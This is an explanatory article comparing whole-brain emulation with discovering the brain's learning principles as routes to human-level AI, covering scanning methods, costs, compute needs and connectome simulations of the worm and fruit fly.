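# Copying the brain or discovering how it learns: two routes to human-level AI

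## What are the two routes, and what would each have to deliver?

Human-level AI is a computer system that can do the range of cognitive work an adult human can. Human brains already do that work, and researchers have proposed two ways of using them as a guide to building such a system. One is whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, turning the scan into a computer model, and running the model. When the aim is to preserve a particular person's memories and character, this is usually called mind uploading. The other is to find out how brains learn, build a machine that learns by the same principles (a brain-like AI), and then teach it. Which of the two looks more promising depends partly on how much of human intelligence DNA specifies and how much people acquire through experience.

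### Neurons, networks and genomes

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other neurons along branches called dendrites. If the signals add up to enough, it fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at synapses, junctions where the pulse makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the web summary of a long survey of the field, puts the number of neurons in an adult human brain at about 86 billion. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with experience. These changes, called plasticity, are how a brain learns.

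Artificial neural networks, the basis of nearly all current AI, borrow this vocabulary and a much simplified version of the design. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed mathematical function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer of units. The weights start out random. In training, a program gives the network an example and measures how far the output is from the desired one. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the weights store what the network has learned, much as synapses are thought to store most of what a person has learned.

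A brain also inherits information through its genome, independently of its own experience. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so holds two bits, for a total of less than one gigabyte. In *After Life*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) described evolution and learning as two processes that store information in different places. Evolution stores it in DNA, where he counted "about a billion carefully chosen bits", and learning stores it in the changeable connections between cells. An emulator would copy the information in those connections wholesale, while a builder of brain-like AI would try to recover what matters in the DNA and have the AI learn the rest anew.

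### What makes a copy an emulation

The field's central distinction, between simulation and emulation, comes from the roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the full version of the survey, illustrates the difference with a language model (a network that predicts the next word of a text) trained on one person's diary. The model can pick up the diarist's style and opinions. If someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation of the diarist would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine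 the state of the diarist's brain.

A much fuller record would have the same problem. Sandberg and Bostrom considered the suggestion of rebuilding a person's brain from a record of all their sensory experiences and actions. They compared a lifetime's record, at less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, with the brain's synaptic strengths, which number at least 10¹⁴. That leaves about two bits per synapse, and the record would also have to determine which of some 10²² possible connections exist. The bit count reflects the recording equipment of 2006. Better cameras would raise it, but the extra visual detail would reveal little about which synapses changed in response to what the person saw.

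The distinction also has a mathematical form, which Sandberg and Bostrom give in a footnote. Let a system have a state x that changes by a rule f under inputs I, and let a function g turn the state into outputs:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own rule F and output function G, simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state, the same inputs yield the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. No model of a brain is likely to meet even the simulation standard strictly, because brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until the two systems behave differently. Even three neurons can be enough for chaos. The roadmap therefore suggests requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise,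 so that an observer could not tell the model's behaviour from something the original might have done.

Whole-brain emulation would model the brain at some chosen level of detail, and nobody hopes to model every atom. Sandberg and Bostrom assume scale separation, which means that at some level between the atom and the whole brain, individual events at finer scales no longer matter. A programmer can similarly reproduce a computer's logic without tracking the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids have no such level, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if brains have none either.

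### The minimal requirements

Zanichelli and colleagues set five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must achieve to count as an emulation. Schons sets a higher standard, which he calls biologically faithful emulation, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a companion piece for newcomers. The table compares the two. A point neuron, in the fourth row, is a model neuron with no spatial shape that sums its inputs and fires at a threshold. A multi-compartment neuron divides the cell into segments, each with its own electrical state. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that alter how neurons respond to their other inputs.

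| | Minimal emulation (Zanichelli and colleagues) | Faithful emulation (Schons) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Approximately all | All |
| Wiring | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses | Verified wiring diagram |
| Cell types | Diversity of types | Diverse neural and non-neural cells |
| Neuron model | Point neurons or better | Detailed multi-compartment neurons |
| Timing | Timescale of spikes | Milliseconds |
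| Plasticity | Not listed | Full growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulation | Not listed | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Body | Not listed | Virtual body |

A model that passes the minimal test is only a candidate. To find out how accurate it is, researchers have to compare its predictions with a living brain.

For human-level AI, the row on plasticity matters most. A model could satisfy all five minimal requirements with its synapses frozen. It might then hold everything an adult knew on the day of the scan but, unlike the adult, be unable to form lasting new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion for reproducing human-typical behaviour includes "full-range learning capacity". The emulation route therefore has to reproduce the brain's ability to learn as well as what it has already learned, even though the route's appeal lies mainly in the latter.

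The survey's two versions define "whole-brain" differently. In the full text, Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, while the web summary requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A fruit-fly model that Schons describes has about 127,000 of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, or about 91%, so it meets the first definition but not the second. From here on, "whole brain" means at least 90% of the neurons.

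### The three parts of a learning principle

The target of the other route, discovering how the brain learns, takes more explaining than a scan does. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a paper on networks as models of sight, defines three components that engineers specify when they design an artificial network. The architecture is the arrangement of the units and their connections. The objective is the system's goal, usually a number that training should raise or lower. The update rule determines how the weights change to move toward that goal. In a language model, the architecture is a deep stack of layers, the objective is to predict the next word, and the update rule adjusts each weight according to the error that backpropagation assigns to it.

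Each component has a counterpart in the brain, at least in principle. The architecture would be the layout of regions and cell types, and the wiring that forms during development. The update rule would be the chemistry by which a synapse strengthens or weakens. The objective is the hardest to identify, because nobody specified one. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, hypothesise that the brain optimises many objectives, which differ between regions and change over development. On that view, the recipe would have to include where and when each objective applies. The scheme may also fit brains poorly, because engineers devised it to describe their own systems.

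Brain-like AI would have to deliver an architecture, an objective and an update rule that work together. Without an objective, an update rule has nothing to improve, and even a good objective may be of little use if the architecture cannot represent the answer. This route does not require any particular person's connectome, or the brain scan needed to obtain it.

### An educated adult or a newborn

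The two products would differ most on their first day. Sandberg and Bostrom rank levels of success in emulation. The lowest are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines the two. Next comes a model that shows basic brain states such as sleep and waking, then one with the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. An "individual brain emulation" ranks above that and retains most of the memories and skills of the scanned brain. At a still higher level, the emulation can fill a social role, for example by performing all the tasks of some normally human job. An emulated surgeon would know surgery when the program started, and nobody would need to know how she had learned it. She would need a body, simulated or robotic, and an environment to act in.

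A machine built on learning principles would start out knowing very little. Turing (1950) proposed one in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, long before anyone had a plan for scanning brains. He suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one that imitates an adult's. He presumed that a child's brain is like a new notebook: "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program, and he assumed that the teaching would take about as much work as it does for a human child. Proudfoot (2017) traces the idea's descendants in robotics, where researchers aim to build machines that can point, smile and recognise a carer's face, as an infant can.

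The need for schooling is less of a handicap for software, because only the first machine has to be taught and later ones can be copies of it. The teaching also need not go at a child's pace. How much work it takes to teach the first machine depends on how much experience it needs in order to learn.

### Where the two ideas came from

The idea of moving a mind out of its brain is older than the computer. Sandberg and Bostrom trace it from J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells one by one with synthetic parts, through science fiction such as Arthur C. Clarke's *City and the Stars* (1956). They credit the first careful technical analysis to Ralph Merkle, who predicted in 1989 that a complete analysis of the cellular connectivity of something as large as a human brain was "only a few decades away". Almost four decades later, *How far are we from a human brain simulation*,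 the Allen Institute's commentary on the 2025 survey, puts human brain emulation at "likely a few decades away". Merkle meant only the wiring, so the forecasts are not quite the same, but their similarity is a reason to be cautious about dates.

Moravec brought the idea to a wide readership in *Mind Children* (1988). In his best-known scene, a robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that models it. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program and, on feeling no difference, lets the surgeon remove the tissue. The surgeon repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. Moravec offered copying as a way for people to keep up with intelligent machines, not as a way to build them. He expected roboticists to reach human-level AI by adding abilities a few at a time, as evolution had done,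 and occasionally looking to animal nervous systems for answers.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil linked the two routes, expecting reverse-engineering of the brain to supply methods for AI and uploading to follow later. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom treated copying the brain, or emulation, as an engineering project, with success criteria and a list of assumptions that could fail. They argued that it needs a database of low-level facts and the local rules by which brain states change, but little understanding of the brain as a whole. They also thought emulation had a well-defined goal, while AI researchers at the time had no clear way to measure how far they were from success. Still, they listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treated the two as separate paths to machines far more capable than people, and noted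 that emulation relies more on technology and less on theoretical insight.

Advocates of the learning route have usually argued that it is more efficient. In MIT's *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain*, first published in 2018, the neuroscientist James DiCarlo pointed out that many algorithms might explain a single human ability, so engineers who ignore the brain would struggle to find the right one. Measurements of brains and behaviour narrow the search.

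### AI that copies no brain

Today's dominant AI systems came by neither route. A large language model starts with random weights and learns from text, much of it collected from the internet, and no brain scan is involved. Schons writes that these models have surpassed humans in many cognitive tasks, but that their neural networks have very little in common with brain tissue. He classes them as simulations, which match human behaviour without reproducing its underlying causes. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares them to glass crystals that imitate the sparkle of a diamond.

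DiCarlo's account of the same technology gives the brain more credit. He says the 2012 breakthrough in machine vision came when researchers combined multi-layered networks modelled on the visual system with mathematical theories of how such networks might learn. Both accounts can be right, because engineers took a broad layout from neuroscience and then developed it by trial and error, testing how well it performed without requiring it to resemble the brain. Present-day AI is best treated as a third case, since it draws partly on the study of brains but does not have to follow their learning principles.

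Its success complicates the choice between the other two, which depends on where the information behind human intelligence lies. If most of it is in a compact inherited recipe, finding the recipe looks attractive, because it would be less than a gigabyte and schooling could supply the rest. If most of it is in detail that a brain accumulates over decades, copying looks better, because a scan would capture that detail without anyone having to recreate the experience that produced it. The second inference is weaker, because much of what people learn is also recorded in books and other media, and a machine with a suitable recipe could learn it from there. The case for copying therefore depends on brains acquiring a large amount of information that a new learner could not readily get from any other source.

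## How would a human brain be scanned and run, and what would it take?

Some method exists for every step of whole-brain emulation, and researchers have completed most of the steps for the fruit fly's brain. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, which accounts for much of the difficulty of emulating it.

### Preserving, cutting and imaging

The scan destroys the brain. Technicians pump fixative chemicals through it at death to preserve its structure, then remove it and cut it up, because no microscope can resolve the smallest details deep inside solid tissue. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two cells at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Researchers generally want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometres. Laboratories routinely work with slabs about a millimetre thick, but smooth slabs are harder to cut from bigger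 brains, and any tissue lost at a cut interrupts the axons that ran through it.

Electron microscopy has supplied the images for nearly all existing connectomes. In one common version, researchers stain a block of tissue with heavy metals to make cell membranes stand out, cut it by machine into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron beam. The images show the shape of every cell and the position of every synapse. They show very little about which molecules are present, including the receptors at a synapse and the ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through) in a neuron's membrane. Those molecules help determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires. Electron microscopy also tends to miss gap junctions, where two neurons are coupled electrically.

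Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead of sharpening the microscope. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart evenly. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details closer than about 250 nanometres, but after a 16-fold expansion it can resolve features that were originally about 20 nanometres apart. Antibodies can then mark particular proteins in the same sample. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a version called LICONN, which Tavakoli and colleagues used in 2025 to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Tavakoli's team could tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and see gap junctions.

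The method still misses most molecules, since laboratories have labelled only about 20 proteins in one specimen, with repeated staining. Nobody has tried it on anything close to a human brain. A 16-fold expansion in each direction multiplies volume by 4,096, so a 1.2-litre brain would become about five cubic metres of gel, and it is unclear whether the gel would swell evenly enough across so many pieces.

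X-rays can penetrate thicker samples and have resolved single synapses under special laboratory conditions. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of synchrotron facilities, is the only project that aims to X-ray an entire human brain. It is working at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is enough to map cells and long-range fibres but too coarse to show synapses.

### How many microscopes?

The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that these microscopes have an effective speed of 100 to 200 million voxels per second, allowing for downtime and sample changes. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels that are 10 nanometres on each side. Twenty microscopes would need about four years to image it at 200 million voxels per second each.

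A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. If the resolution and speed stay the same and the work scales with volume, imaging it would take about 190,000 microscope-years, or 19,000 machines running for a decade. At the lower speed the figure doubles. The survey also cites a published estimate between the two, of 30,000 machines for a decade. A less favourable estimate for the mouse, 40 to 50 microscopes for five years, would scale to between 480,000 and 600,000 microscope-years. These calculations cover imaging alone and assume that no tissue has to be scanned twice. A single advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million to set up, so 30,000 of them would cost between $15 billion and $300 billion, excluding staff and maintenance.

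Expansion microscopy is currently slower. LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and at that rate a human brain would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. But it used a standard, fairly inexpensive microscope. Another system, ExA-SPIM, costs $175,000 to $250,000 and records voxels about 56 times as fast, although so far its resolution is far too coarse for tracing neurons. Combining its speed with LICONN's preparation would reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years, but nobody has built such a system, so that figure is an engineering target.

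The images would also need a lot of storage. At two bytes per voxel, a mouse brain would fill about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) and a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. The world's entire digital storage capacity in 2025 was around 16,000 exabytes. One recent method compresses electron-microscope images by up to 128 times without harming the later tracing, which would bring a human brain down to about 20 exabytes. Moving the data looks feasible too. A one-year scan would produce about 600 terabits per second before compression, and detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider already generate about 8,000.

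### Tracing the wires

Software first aligns neighbouring images and then decides which voxels belong to the same neuron. It can mistakenly split one neuron into several pieces or merge different neurons into one. Even small error rates matter because axons are long. An axon that runs for a millimetre crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart, and one wrong merge can attach the rest of it to the wrong cell. Human proofreaders therefore check the results.

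Checking the largest piece of human brain imaged at this resolution has been slow. In 2024, Shapson-Coe and colleagues described the sample, about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex removed during epilepsy surgery. The images took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes), and software identified about 16,000 cells and about 150 million synapses. Experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, and the original release included only 104 proofread cells. The sample is about one part in 1.2 million of a 1,200-cubic-centimetre brain, or 0.00008%. Zanichelli and colleagues give its share as both 0.00007%, which is about right, and 0.000001%, which is far too low.

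At 3.5 hours per neuron, proofreading 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours. Better software is quickly reducing the time needed. A 2025 preprint on PATHFINDER reports an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed on high-quality images. Even if that gain carried over fully to human tissue, the work would still occupy 1.8 million people for a year. Mapping a human connectome therefore requires software whose output needs almost no checking.

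Another approach uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of marker proteins, so that researchers can recognise two distant fragments as parts of the same cell. The research organisation E11 Bio has tested this with 18 proteins in mouse hippocampus and reports an eightfold improvement in automatic tracing accuracy. Neurons must make the proteins while they are alive, so a human scan would require gene therapy throughout the person's brain before death. The viruses mentioned in the survey reach only 5 to 20% of cells.

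The survey estimates that the full cost of reconstructing one neuron, from preparing the tissue to proofreading, has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to roughly $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. Mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled, and Schons puts the current cost at more than $1,000 per mouse neuron. At that price, a human connectome would cost over $86 trillion.

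### Giving each part its properties

Besides the connectome, a program needs the strength, sign (excitatory or inhibitory) and time course of every synapse. It also needs properties of every neuron, such as how much input makes it fire.

Researchers can measure some of this directly in small animals by recording neural activity, but they cannot do so across a human brain. One study with a high-density probe recorded up to about 100 human neurons at once, for 10 to 20 minutes during surgery. Light scatters on its way to neurons deep in a large brain, which limits optical recording even in mice. Schons thinks robust whole-brain recording in mice may not come until late this century, if at all.

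Researchers would therefore have to infer the properties from structure. Some evidence suggests that this can work. In 2021, Holler and colleagues recorded from pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex, imaged the same synapses, and showed that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. Zanichelli and colleagues propose extending this approach by collecting wiring, molecular labels and activity from the same individual worms, fish and flies, learning how structure predicts function, and applying the results to mammals. Researchers would also have to stimulate neurons one at a time, because many different settings of a model can produce the same activity and passive recording cannot tell them apart. The plan assumes that rules found in small animals carry over to human cortex, and Schons himself calls generalisations from millimetre-sized animals to larger brains speculative.

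Plasticity is harder still, because a scan captures one moment and does not show the rules by which synapses change over hours or years. Researchers cannot yet reliably track these changes across living tissue at the scale of synapses. In their short summary of the survey, Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a shortage of good experimental data is a bigger obstacle to better brain models than hardware or algorithms.

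### How much arithmetic does a brain need?

The computing power and storage needed to run a human brain depend on the level of detail simulated, and nobody knows which level is sufficient. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave ranges of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second for computing power and 5 × 10¹⁵ to about 10²⁸ bits for storage. El Capitan, a supercomputer completed in 2024, can perform about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. That is well above the low end of the roadmap's range, but reaching the high end would take more than 500 billion such machines.

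Most large models use neurons from the cheap end. The simplest spiking model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a kind of point neuron, which has one equation:

τ du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R I(t).

Here u is the voltage across the cell's membrane, u₀ its resting value, I the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance, and τ the time the voltage takes to leak away. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the program resets the voltage. Hodgkin–Huxley models, named after the physiologists who published the original in 1952, also track the opening and closing of ion channels. Multi-compartment models repeat those equations for each segment of the cell.

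The table uses operation counts from Zanichelli and colleagues. The last column shows these counts multiplied by 86 billion neurons, and the last row is based on the assumption that five compartments require five times as many operations as one.

| Neuron model | Operations per neuron per millisecond | Operations per second for all human neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
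| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | A few hundred to over 1,000 | About 3 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, five compartments | About five times as many | About 10¹⁷ to 5 × 10¹⁷ |

These totals leave out the synapses, which usually take more computation than the neurons. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ of them. A conventional simulation updates everything every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second, which comes to 10¹⁸ synapse updates per second, each taking several operations. An event-driven simulation instead updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Human neurons typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second at rest, so this method would cut the number of synapse updates by a factor of 2,500 or more. The reduction in total computation would be smaller, because tracking so many events also takes computation, and most software for graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used for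 most AI) offers little support for this method.

Zanichelli and colleagues made their own estimates for two scenarios, a simple one with integrate-and-fire neurons and a moderately complex one with five-compartment neurons and synapses that weaken briefly after use. They estimated that a fly brain would fit on a single modern GPU, a mouse brain would need a small cluster, and a human brain would need a cluster comparable to xAI's Colossus, which had about 100,000 GPUs when they wrote. Both scenarios leave out neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells, and the long-term plasticity that an emulation needs to learn. Some researchers suspect that a faithful model would need hundreds of compartments per neuron, which would multiply the computing power required again.

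### Why memory is the tighter limit

The peak speed of processors has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch stored numbers, has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over a decade, peak processor speed grows about 240-fold, memory bandwidth 10-fold and link speed 5-fold.

A fast processor running a brain model spends much of its time waiting for data, more than with many other programs, because each synapse has its own stored state and the computer does only a little arithmetic on it before moving on to the next. Spikes add another delay. When a neuron fires, the signal must reach thousands of target cells, many of them on other chips, and in a conventional simulation all the chips must finish a step before any can start the next. Running in real time with 0.1-millisecond steps means completing 10,000 steps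 every second.

Simulating a mouse brain would take more GPUs for memory than for arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that its neurons would need 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory each, or 1 to 2 terabytes in all, and about 10¹⁴ operations per second. One top GPU can do that much arithmetic, but the largest they mention holds 288 gigabytes, so the model would have to be spread over four to eight. If human neurons need as much memory as mouse neurons, storing a model of a human brain would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or 4,500 to 9,000 of those GPUs.

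Neuromorphic computers use event-driven chips that imitate spiking neurons. This reduces communication traffic, but the machines still support too few synapses. Intel's Hala Point system, at Sandia National Laboratories, supports 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such systems would provide enough neurons for a human brain, but matching the roughly 164 trillion synapses of the neocortex alone would take almost 1,300.

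### What supercomputers have run so far

Two teams have run models with tens of billions of neurons. Yamazaki and colleagues (2021) simulated a human-scale cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, on Japan's K computer. Their model had 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, and it reproduced a reflexive eye movement. Computing one second of activity took nearly ten minutes. The program chose the connections at random from bell-shaped distributions, using typical distances and probabilities from anatomical studies.

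Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses in their Digital Twin Brain. That is less than half the lowest estimate for the number of synapses in a real brain. The simulation ran on 14,012 GPUs, 65 to 119 times slower than real time depending on how often the neurons fired. The team used brain scans with voxels three millimetres wide to get the density of neurons in each voxel and the probability of connections between voxels, and the program generated individual connections to match. Each GPU had 16 gigabytes of memory, so the machine had fewer than five bytes for each synapse.

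The team tuned the model to functional MRI recordings, which measure blood flow as an indirect sign of activity, and reached a correlation of 0.75 with the recorded signal across the cortex. This is limited evidence that the model's wiring matches a brain's, because the signal in each voxel averages over a very large number of neurons, and many different wirings could produce the same average. The run showed that a computer can simulate a brain-sized network at reduced speed and with simple neurons, but it did not reproduce the wiring of any person's brain.

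Large models of rodent cortex have also relied on generated wiring. The Blue Brain Project's recent model of rat cortex has 4.2 million multi-compartment neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. To connect the neurons, the project's software filled a virtual volume with neuron shapes, placed synapses where branches came close together, and removed enough synapses to match measured densities. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this yields a brain realistically connected only "in the statistical sense". A 2020 model of mouse visual cortex from the Allen Institute, with about 230,000 neurons, drew on more data from the circuit it represents, but its connections also had to be inferred from measured statistics.

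A statistical description of the brain's wiring has a serious shortcoming for emulation, because experience changes particular connections and the description averages those changes away. A network with the right overall connection densities might help scientists study how cortex works, but it would contain nothing a person had learned.

### Attaching a body

A program connecting an emulation to a body would have to translate images and sounds into spikes in the sensory nerves, much as a cochlear implant does for sound, and spikes in motor neurons into movement. Physics engines built for robotics, such as MuJoCo, already simulate limbs and contact forces for virtual bodies, and biomechanics researchers have detailed models of muscles and skeletons. According to Schons, no rodent brain model controls a virtual body yet.

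Researchers disagree about how closely an emulation's body must match the original. People learn to move with limbs of a particular length and weight, and hormones from the rest of the body constantly influence mood and drive, so an emulation in a generic body might lose skills or feel unlike its former self. But people who lose limbs or organs keep their memories and character. The question matters a great deal for mind uploading, while for human-level AI a serviceable body is probably enough if the emulation can learn to use it, which again requires working plasticity.

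### Published dates and prices

The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly in three to eight years. Zanichelli and colleagues say that models of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars per project. The two estimates are not independent, because Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute is one of Zanichelli's co-authors. Zanichelli and colleagues also hope to attract researchers and funders to the field, which gives them some incentive to be optimistic.

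Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse emulation project would cost $1 billion or more and a human one $10 billion or more. They describe human emulation as a project on the scale of CERN or the Human Genome Project, "in about a decade or more". That phrase seems to refer to when a coalition for a project of that size might form, since the Allen Institute expects a human emulation to take a few decades. The institute also expects it to need something like an entire data centre. The $10 billion is best read as a minimum, because the same summary gives $100 billion as the budget threshold for a human connectome alone.

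Even $100 billion would be enough only if each neuron cost little more than a dollar to map. Zanichelli and colleagues project a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would be a hundredfold fall from the zebrafish price within five years. The previous fall, from the worm to the zebrafish, was about 165-fold and took almost four decades. The price could fall much faster if software takes over nearly all the proofreading, and PATHFINDER's reported gains suggest that this may be possible. But the $1 price would have to apply to mammalian neurons, which now cost more than ten times as much as zebrafish neurons, and it would cover only the wiring.

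## What happened when researchers ran the wiring of a worm, a fly and a piece of mouse cortex?

Researchers can use small animals to test how far a brain's wiring determines what it does. They take a finished connectome, add rules for how neurons affect one another, run the resulting model on a computer, and compare it with living animals.

### The worm

If a wiring diagram were enough to reproduce an animal, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* should have been easy. It is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons in its hermaphrodite form. Every worm has the same neurons with much the same connections, so a researcher can find a given neuron in any individual. Its wiring diagram, or connectome, dates from 1986, although *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that a major gap remained in the ventral cord, the bundle of nerves along the belly.

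OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011, set out to simulate a whole worm in software. Its simulated body bends and crawls realistically when a program sends waves of contraction to the muscles, but the project has not reproduced the worm's range of behaviour from a model of its nervous system. Zhao and colleagues got further in 2024 with BAAIWorm, which combines detailed models of 136 neurons with a soft body in simulated fluid. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractant, as real worms do. However, the team had adjusted the strengths of the connections until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the result shows that the wiring is compatible with the behaviour but not that it predicts it.

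Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* by measuring the signals themselves. They genetically altered worms so that a pulse of light could activate one neuron at a time, and used a microscope to record calcium levels, a sign of activity, in the other neurons of the head. Using 113 worms, they measured responses in 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, met their strict standard for a reliable response. They then built a model from the connectome, using gene expression to estimate whether each connection excites or inhibits, and stimulated the same neurons in the model.

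Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to one another than neurons several steps apart, and pairs with large responses in the model tended to have larger responses in the worm. But the model predicted the sizes of the responses so badly that its R² was below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Randi and colleagues then let a program choose the best strength and sign for every connection in the wiring diagram. The model's predictions improved but were still poor.

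One reason is that the worm's neurons also communicate without synapses. They release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift to any cell with a matching receptor. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet stimulating it activated several neurons that should have stayed silent according to the model. Those responses shrank or vanished in mutant worms with a defect in neuropeptide release. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only this way, and some of the signals arrived in less than a second.

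The team immobilised the worms, and the genetic changes had already made them sluggish, so their signalling may differ from that of healthy animals. Wrong assumptions about timing in the model could also explain part of the mismatch. But many directly connected pairs showed no response in the worm, and that evidence does not depend on the model. The measured signals also predicted spontaneous activity in other worms better than the wiring did. Modellers have begun to use the atlas as a benchmark, for example in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, which covers a core group of neurons that control movement.

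### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly has produced better results. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 of the adult brain's neurons using the FlyWire connectome, a map of one female's brain. Their model leaves out almost everything except the wiring, so it is a good test of how much the wiring can explain.

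The team first gave every neuron a sign. Other researchers' software had predicted from the microscope images which neurotransmitter each synapse releases. If more than half of a neuron's output synapses appeared to release GABA or glutamate, the team treated the neuron as inhibitory, and otherwise as excitatory. They then calculated the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i:

wⱼᵢ = ± (number of synapses from j to i) × 0.275 millivolts.

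The constant of 0.275 millivolts is the same for every synapse in the brain and is the model's only free parameter. The team chose it so that MN9 would fire at about 80% of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. MN9 is a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The other settings came from earlier studies.

All the neurons are identical leaky integrate-and-fire units. Each has a voltage v and a quantity g that stands for the input it has recently received:

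dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T,  dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ/τ.

When neuron j fires, gᵢ rises by wⱼᵢ after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. The input then fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage drifts back to its resting value of −52 millivolts with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. With these values, to fire, a resting neuron needs either simultaneous input through about 160 excitatory synapses or repeated input through fewer.

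The model has no activity until someone stimulates it, because every neuron has a resting firing rate of zero. In each experiment, the team made selected sensory neurons fire at random times with a fixed average rate. They simulated one second of activity 30 times and counted the spikes in the rest of the brain.

### How the predictions held up in live flies

Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second activated MN9 in every run. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random, only one of 100 shuffled versions activated it, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

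They then compared the model with earlier experiments and with new ones in which they used light to switch genetically chosen neurons on or off. The table gives some of the results.

| Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ten known cell types respond to sugar | 10 of 10 |
| Activating each of those ten activates MN9 | 8 of 10 |
| Silencing each of the five known to be necessary clearly weakens MN9's response to sugar | 3 of 5 |
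| Activating each of 106 cell types does or does not extend the proboscis | 101 of 106 |
| Silencing each of six cell types weakens the response to water | 5 of 6 |
| Silencing each of five others does not | 4 of 5 |

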